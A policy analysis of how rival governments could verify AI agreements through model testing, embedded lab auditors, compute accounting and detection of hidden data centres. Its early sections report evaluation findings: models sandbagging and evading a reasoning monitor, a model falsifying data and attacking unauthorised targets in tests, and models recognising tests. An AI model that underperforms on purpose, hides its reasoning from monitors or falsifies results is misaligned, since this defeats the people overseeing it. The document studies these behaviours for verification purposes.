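The blue team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading their answers and examining their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still worse than guessing. Between rival states, the false positives might do as much damage as the missed deception, because each would in effect accuse the other government of cheating.

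The blue team had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test always restored its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score after training did not prove that anyone had cheated. But two governments could agree to retrain every model before testing it and judge only the higher score, without deciding who was at fault. That would require the developer to let a rival retrain its model. The method may also be less reliable than these results suggest, because both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own may be harder to restore.

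Newer models are better at hiding what they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when OpenAI told it to do badly. OpenAI then had another model read Astra's written reasoning to look for sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught nearly all such questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

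The model in that experiment was following instructions. There is much less evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and found no explicit case. It also compared scores on about 200 tasks at different points in training and found eight sudden declines, most of which had ordinary causes such as refusals. Anthropic also found no cases of sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5 in 2026. But it admitted, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, that its transcript check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words.

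These checks are somewhat reassuring about a model's own tendencies, but they do not address the possibility that would worry a rival most, that a government orders a lab to train its model to underperform. The game run by Taylor and colleagues is much closer to that case.

### Did the model know it was a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, matters most for tests of conduct. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

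A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but some clearly do. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo believed that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies, good or bad, because evaluation awareness was so high and testing time so short.

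Testers can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which a model mentions a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found that each model's internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written responses showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show it.

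Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. A government therefore can't correct for the effect simply by lowering the score.

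Testers with access to a model's internal workings could try to adjust its internal activity so that it behaves in tests as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Testers could also compare test results with records of real use, but a developer is unlikely to show its customers' conversations to a foreign government.

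### What did the test leave out?

A test can only find the dangers that someone thought to look for. UK AISI, which also tested Astra before release, acknowledged that it had covered only a "small band of undesired behaviors". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

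Harack and colleagues describe risks from systems that combine several smaller models, where testing each model might not show what the whole system can do. Brundage and colleagues write that testing models in isolation cannot cover how a company uses and protects them.

Rivalry further limits what the tests can cover, because the developer's government will want to approve the questions. Harack and colleagues imagine a tester checking whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a military weakness. The developer's side would have good reason to refuse such a question, but it could also use a right of refusal to stop testers from checking for a forbidden ability. If the developer sees all the questions in advance, it can prepare the model for them.

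### What a clean record can show

A single success in a test, such as breaking into a well-defended network, proves that a model has an ability, provided that it did not cheat or receive help. Even a hundred failures would not prove that it lacks the ability, because another attempt might succeed. A developer accused of building a dangerous model therefore cannot use test results to clear it, while its accuser needs only one success to support the accusation.

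For behaviour that occurs at random, statistics can put an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. A model at that limit would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

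Apollo ran its research task another 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the true rate of falsification under those conditions is probably no more than 0.015 per cent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In practice, trials are often not independent. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was in a test, and because the set consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios (quoted in Willison 2025). If every version of a scenario produced the same result, even 1,000 runs would amount to three independent trials, and three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

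Trials chosen by testers also don't necessarily resemble real use. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, UK AISI found that Astra attacked targets it was not supposed to in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. A tester who used only the second version would have estimated a rate thirty times lower. Someone trying to misuse a model will look for whichever wording works best and keep using it, so an average over the testers' wordings is a poor measure of the risk.

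Evaluation awareness weakens the limit again. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognised are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognised half of the 1,000 trials, only 500 count and the limit doubles to 0.6 per cent. If it recognised them all, the trials set no limit. A model can recognise a test without showing it, so the testers don't know which case applies. A developer that wants to deceive them would try to make the model recognise every trial.

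### Why test at all?

Supporters of testing can accept all of this and still argue that imperfect tests are much better than none. Many dangerous releases would probably result from haste or ignorance rather than deception. A careless developer has not prepared its model to fool anyone, and a foreign team may well find a serious hazard that the developer missed. Tests can also catch some deliberate deception. In a practice round before the main game, Taylor and colleagues used simpler sandbagging models, and ordinary questioning mostly worked, although one model escaped detection.

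The British experience supports this argument. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its experts needed to find a general method of doing this rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Even without proof that a model is safe, companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and governments get early warning of what the next models may be able to do.

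Mutual tests could provide the same benefits and help American and Chinese testers develop shared methods. These are good reasons to test, but the benefits depend on developers wanting to find their own mistakes. UK AISI works in partnership with the companies whose models it examines, so its record does not show how well it would do against a company trying to mislead it.

### Which rules can a test verify?

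| Agreed rule | What a test can establish |
|---|---|
| Allow an agreed set of tests before release | Compliance, since the other side runs the tests itself |
| Release no model that scores above an agreed limit | Compliance, if testers can confirm that the tested version is the released one |
| Release no model able to help build a biological weapon | A breach, if the model gives such help, but never compliance |
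| Keep safeguards on for every customer | Whether they worked when and where testers checked |
| Train no model with more than an agreed amount of computing | Very little, since ability is only a rough guide to the computing used |
| Slow the pace of AI research | Almost nothing |

Governments can make a rule easier to verify by basing it on a test score instead of an ability. Both sides can check that a model scores below 60 on a particular test, but not that it is unable to help build a weapon. But a rule based on scores gives developers a reason to lower the score without removing the danger.

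Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agreements in general. They consider an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks verifiable today, within political limits. They think rules about what data centres may compute are not yet verifiable, but could be after five years of serious effort.

Testing is an especially poor way to verify a limit on the pace of research. A test of a finished model does not show how many experiments the lab ran or how much of the work AI did. If a lab submits a slightly improved model every six months, its research may have slowed, or it may be submitting old models and using the new ones itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than the ones it submitted. They add that two important uses, cyber operations and AI development, may be hard to detect from outside.

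## What would embedded auditors see and do inside a lab?

A limit on the pace of AI research governs a lab's daily work, so anyone checking compliance has to watch the lab at work. Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders similar access to do this, but they differ greatly in who those outsiders would be.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. They would look at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate, later part of the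 plan. Anthropic adopted the evaluator step on its own and announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive this access.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to labs and data centres, and read-only access to the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The essay compares their view to that of a chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything.

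According to the essay, most of the necessary records already exist, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Inspectors could direct AI agents to search these records for possible violations. The agents could be the company's own or trusted ones from outside, but a distrustful government would surely insist on outside agents, since a lab could train its own to overlook violations.

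| | Amodei's embedded evaluators | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters the lab | An outside organisation such as METR | Inspectors from the United States and China |
| Who lets them in | The company, unless a law requires it | Both governments, by agreement |
| What they check | The company's safety practices and commitments, incidents, training processes | Agreed limits on AI development |
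| What they can see | What an employee can see | Premises, hardware, messages, work logs, code and computing records |

"Employee-like" access doesn't specify which employee's permissions an evaluator would have. A junior engineer may be unable to open another team's files, while a security chief can see almost everything. An evaluator with the engineer's permissions could work at the lab for a year without learning about another team's project.

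### A month of auditing

Suppose a lab has 100,000 AI chips. In a 30-day month they can supply 72 million chip-hours (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days). The lab gives its auditors this invented account of how it used them:

| Declared use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 |
| Post-training | 12 |
| Smaller experiments | 8 |
| Serving customers | 14 |
| Internal use of models | 4 |
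| Repairs and idle time | 2 |
| **Total** | **70** |

The account leaves 2 million chip-hours unexplained. That is less than 3 per cent of the total, but if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on average, it comes to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the most powerful models of 2024. The auditors have to find out whether the cause is a few badly labelled jobs or a hidden training run.

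Brundage and colleagues call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting and warn that it is technically hard. The auditors must also confirm the declared total of 100,000 chips, because the accounts can balance even if the inventory omits some chips. They can count the racks in the data centre and compare the total with purchase records and electricity bills.

They then read the experiment logs. A good log records who or what started each job, which code and data it used, how many chips it ran on and what it produced. If a job labelled as a customer-service test saved new versions of the weights, the auditors should ask about it, because simply running a model doesn't change its weights.

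Nobody can read every entry. The AI Frontiers essay suggests starting with the jobs that use the most computing power and checking whether their purpose is to make models more capable. If the lab ran 50,000 jobs in the month and the largest 500 used 90% of the computing power, a small team could read those 500. The team would also have to draw its own random sample of the other 49,500, because otherwise the lab could hide a forbidden run by splitting it into small jobs.

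Interviews help auditors interpret the records. An auditor might ask two engineers separately to explain the same job, or ask a safety researcher whether managers usually follow the written procedure for releasing a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels through which employees can report wrongdoing, since staff are unlikely to speak freely if their employer can find out what they said.

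At the end of the month, the auditors write a report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text, and the public would get a shortened version. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

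Auditors would need to report some findings before the next monthly report is due. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to members of Congress would give evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent dangers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An agreement between rivals would need a similar deadline, and auditors would have to report to both governments at the same time so that the host government could not withhold the findings.

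### Checking limits on automated research and post-training

In automated AI research, AI agents propose, program, run and interpret experiments to improve AI, with little human involvement. The AI Frontiers essay treats this as the most dangerous path because the resulting systems might soon be too capable for people to oversee. It suggests limiting how long agents may work alone, monitoring how much computing power the lab uses to run models for its own use, and preventing AI systems from starting training runs or approving the deployment of new models.

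Suppose two governments agree that an agent may work for at most eight hours before a person reviews its work, and that only a person may start a training run. Testing the finished model would not reveal whether a lab followed these rules, but embedded auditors could check the lab's logs, which record when each agent started and stopped and whose account approved each run. If a manager approved 300 runs in an eight-hour day, the manager spent at most 96 seconds on each on average, and the auditors could ask for an explanation of a few of them. They might also find that the lab stops its agents after seven hours and starts new ones with the same notes. The agreement would need to specify whether that counts as a breach.

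Rules about hours, approvals and computing are easier to check than a rule about how much AI speeds up research. METR had a high level of access when it tried to measure the speed-up for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. If they could not settle the question together, American and Chinese inspectors would probably not agree on it either.

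A limit on post-training could cap how much it improves a model. Suppose the cap is 5 points on an agreed test of general ability. The auditors test the versions saved before and after post-training, which score 52 and 61. The 9-point gain is a breach. An outside tester who received only the finished model could not detect it, because they would have no earlier score to compare with the 61.

Auditors can also look at what the lab trains the model to do. The AI Frontiers essay would permit training that makes a model safer, and narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine and formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof that they work as specified). These categories are likely to overlap with forbidden ones, since training a model to write verified programs may make it better at programming in general. Testing the model before and after it trains on a permitted dataset would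 help show whether the dataset had such an effect.

The essay is less clear about who would act on a violation. It describes inspectors limiting how long agents work and blocking a model's deployment, which is hard to reconcile with read-only access. An inspector who can only read can object, but the company or its government would have to stop the work. If they take a month to respond, a short training run will have finished.

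### Which level of assurance would a rival state need?

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how confident an outsider can be in the result.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors work with | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, company statements, a few interviews | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
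| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, computing records, wider interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the samples, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Corrupted monitoring systems, collusion, tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of cheating, unknown flaws in established cryptography |

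Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to find fraud. At AAL-1, they rely largely on what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

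AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment. With adequate compute accounting, they could say that a lab had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. But they assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended. Brundage and colleagues write that a party convinced that the company would exploit any opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

That description fits how the US and Chinese governments see each other's labs. A rival state would therefore need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" and think US–China cooperation on safety standards may ultimately require. Auditors at this level assume that a well-resourced opponent is trying to cheat. They would use attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of what ran on it, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could collect rewards for revealing unaccounted-for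 computing, and specialists would try to defeat the verification system itself.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-4 was not yet feasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year for each engagement, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1.

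The AI Frontiers essay argues instead that inspectors could police a slowdown now, without new technology, if they can read the logs, walk through the data centres and question staff. The time gained could go into developing better methods. Yet these inspectors would depend on monitoring systems the companies already run, and corrupted monitoring is the weakness that separates AAL-3 from AAL-4. Physical presence makes up for some of this, because inspectors can see that chips are running even if the logs are false, but false logs can still disguise what the chips are computing. Whole-lab inspection therefore looks more convincing for a ban on new training runs than for a rule that allows some kinds of training and forbids others.

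### Who pays the auditors, and who can remove them?

An auditor who spends years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there, a problem usually called capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's plan invites it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what employees with the same skills earn to eventually apply for jobs there. If evaluators were paid the same as those employees, Karpf expects the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. Paying six evaluators $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, much of the budget that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the higher levels.

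Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so an honest audit put that income at risk as well as the audit fee. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Its draft bill would let labs pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a lab that chooses its evaluators can still decline to rehire a critical one. Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods between audit and industry jobs from AAL-2 upwards, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors.

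*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and they are hard to avoid in such a small field. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust METR's judgement of Anthropic.

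Auditors' independence also depends on what they can publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the study of research speed-up, METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR reached those conclusions.

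### What can nuclear plants and banks teach?

Amodei and the AI Frontiers essay cite industries where outsiders already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. Federal regulations require the plant to give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

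These inspectors have most of the protections that METR lacks. The plant cannot choose or dismiss them, and it cannot keep its licence if it shuts them out. Plants do pay for inspection, because the commission recovers most of its budget through industry fees, but an inspector doesn't lose a client by writing a critical report. To limit regulatory capture, the commission has long had a policy of moving inspectors after no more than seven years at one site.

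American bank supervisors also keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. Under a 2004 law, senior examiners who oversaw a bank for at least two months of their last year in government must wait a year after leaving before they can work for that bank. Karpf argues that such supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Even legal authority does not fully prevent capture. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found its supervision staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

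Seven years is a long posting in a field that changes as fast as AI. Rotating inspectors more often reduces capture, but between rivals it also spreads a lab's secrets more widely. If a lab hosts six foreign inspectors at a time for ten years, two-year postings will send 30 people home knowing how it works, while five-year postings will send home 12. A power plant faces a much milder form of this problem because its inspectors work for its own country's government.

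### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

In the United States, a proposed bill called the SAFE AI Act would bring AI closer to the nuclear model. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

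Testing models before internal deployment would cover companies' private use of them, which pre-release testing misses. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators already working inside the companies would be well placed to check compliance with such a ban.

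The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, which means July 2028 if the bill became law on January 1, 2027. Amodei also supports writing embedded evaluators into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as one of five principles for legislation, alongside speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

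Evaluators on the government's payroll would not depend on a lab for their income, and a lab could not send them away. But PBS News has described an informal reporting line from CAISI to the White House, which suggests that they would be more exposed to political pressure. An administration that wants American companies to win the AI race may not welcome a finding that slows one of them down.

### Is a foreign inspector a different kind of auditor?

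The main objection to extending any of these models across borders is that a rival government's inspector has a different employer and purpose. Anthropic invited METR, can end the arrangement, and can enforce a confidentiality agreement in an American court. A Chinese inspector would report to the Chinese government, and an American court could do little once that inspector had gone home. Some inspectors might be intelligence officers, and others might have to answer an intelligence officer's questions.

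Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Under whole-lab inspection, a rival state's employees would read such material unredacted. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may already limit what foreign nationals can see, so the United States might have to change its own rules before inspections could begin.

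The AI Frontiers essay replies that states can steal most of these secrets anyway, so inspection would change less than it seems. It adds that the agreement would not depend on trust, because each government has its own interest in ensuring the other isn't developing AI recklessly. If either side refused or later withdrew access, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls or sabotage.

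This answers part of the objection about secrecy but barely addresses the inspectors' motives. A Chinese official in San Francisco is unlikely to soften a report in the hope of a job at Anthropic, so the capture that worries Karpf and Gyges would be a much smaller problem. Such an inspector is more likely to use the access to spy, or to exaggerate a violation to slow a competitor.

Mixed teams could limit both faults. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need several independently chosen teams, possibly from more than one country. If American government evaluators and Chinese inspectors examined the same logs at an American lab, each could challenge the other's account, and a matching team could do the same in China. The Chinese inspectors would still need to see the raw records, because if the Americans decided what to show them, the Chinese government would again be relying on the US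 government's word.

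## How likely would auditors be to catch a violation?

Auditors with access to every record in a lab still have to choose which jobs to investigate. A log entry takes a minute to read, but finding out what a job did may mean going through its code, questioning the engineer who started it and running part of it again. Suppose five of a lab's 500 largest jobs in a month break the agreement, and the auditors, who have time to investigate 50 of the 500, pick them at random. These numbers and the probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative.

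### Drawing a forbidden job

Let *N* be the number of jobs, *m* the number of forbidden ones and *k* the number that the auditors investigate. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* jobs from *N*, and C(*N* − *m*, *k*) of those selections contain no forbidden job. The chance of drawing at least one forbidden job is therefore

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*).

With *N* = 500, *m* = 5 and *k* = 50, the fraction equals 450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496, or about 0.59, so the auditors have about a 41 per cent chance of drawing at least one forbidden job that month. If the lab runs five forbidden jobs every month and the auditors take a fresh sample each month, their chance of drawing at least one within six months is 1 − 0.59⁶, or about 96 per cent.

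Doubling the sample to 100 jobs would raise the chance of including a forbidden job in a given month to 67 per cent. But if the lab fits its forbidden work into one job a month instead of five, a monthly sample of 50 has only a 10 per cent chance of including it, or 47 per cent over six months. A careful violator would therefore run as few forbidden jobs as possible, but those jobs would have to be larger, which makes them easier to pick out.

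Auditors can draw a forbidden job and still miss the violation if they accept a false explanation of it. If they recognise only half of the forbidden jobs they draw, each forbidden job has a 5 per cent chance of exposure instead of 10. The chance of catching the lab falls to about 23 per cent in a month and 79 per cent over six months.

### Catching it in time

The six-month figures apply only to a violation that lasts six months. If the lab needs two months to train a forbidden model, auditors who recognise every forbidden job they draw have a 65 per cent chance of catching the violation before training ends. If they recognise only half of those jobs, the chance is about 40 per cent.

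Governments also need time to respond. If they take a month to confirm a finding and stop the work, only the first month's sample can reveal a two-month violation early enough to stop it, and the chance of that falls back to 41 per cent.

Compute accounting offers a second way to catch the lab. Auditors can check whether the lab had enough computing left over to run a forbidden job, without having to find the job itself. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors check the lab's account partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The chips' owner then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

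The lab in the earlier example could not explain 2 million chip-hours in a month, enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, one month's unexplained hours would be too few for a violation. But a lab can save a half-trained model and continue training it later, and four such months would add up to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Auditors would have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours from month to month.

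A lab could also combine a small gap in its accounts with a small secret site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggests a buffer against this, such as setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit.

### Sites that nobody declared

The estimates so far cover only computing that the auditors know about. If half of all violations took place at undeclared sites, where the chance of detection was only 20 per cent, the overall chance of detection over six months would fall from 96 per cent to 58 per cent (0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 20).

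Even 58 per cent is probably too high, because it assumes that a government that wants to cheat picks the site at random. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that the declared work is what the lab says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips do no other work, and that there are no undeclared chips. A violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the one most likely to fail. In the example, it would put the whole project at an undeclared site, where the chance of detection would be 20 per cent no matter how many auditors worked in the declared labs.

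Counting chips is the most promising way to raise the 20 per cent. AI Frontiers proposes making the leading chip producers hand over production and sales records, which the two governments would compare with the computing power that labs declare. This is practical because so few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, a hidden project cannot grow after the agreement begins.

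Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large facilities.

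Satellite images help detect the largest data centres, because the equipment that cools them is visible from above. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. A government hiding a site would not publish the permits and would try to disguise the cooling equipment.

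Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column below shows how long a site would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above that size.

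| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

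In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site just below 10 megawatts could break the 10²⁴ limit within a week. The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit. The power company can see a 10-megawatt load but not what it is for. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, unlike an office, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the power company's records, which the host government could withhold or falsify.

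Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites can't detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowing and intelligence gathering the most effective methods against covert projects. He suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on a US programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

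Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff has a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year, compared with 5 per cent for a project with 50 staff. As AI systems take over more of the research, a hidden project will need fewer people. Scher warns that once models are good enough at AI research, a secret project would need only computing power.

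Suppose satellite images, power records and chip records each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a site, and whistleblowers have a 30 per cent chance. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the site is 1 − 0.8³ × 0.7, or 64 per cent. In practice they aren't fully independent, because a site small enough to go unnoticed in satellite images also uses less power, contains fewer chips and employs fewer people.

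Researchers are fairly confident that these methods would expose the very largest hidden projects. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 if a government works hard to conceal them.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project studied the same problem for Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, they estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They admit to substantial uncertainty. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000.

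Research needs far less than that. Scher cites a study which found that developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale. If it ran those tests in a monitored data centre, inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods.

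### Six layers

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally cover all four tasks by itself. Three depend on equipment:

- Security features built into AI chips would record what the chips do.
- Network taps would intercept the data that chips send each other, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the activity.

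The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. A violator would have to defeat every layer at once. One who tampered with the chips, for example, would still have to keep engineers from reporting the violation and falsify the power meter readings.

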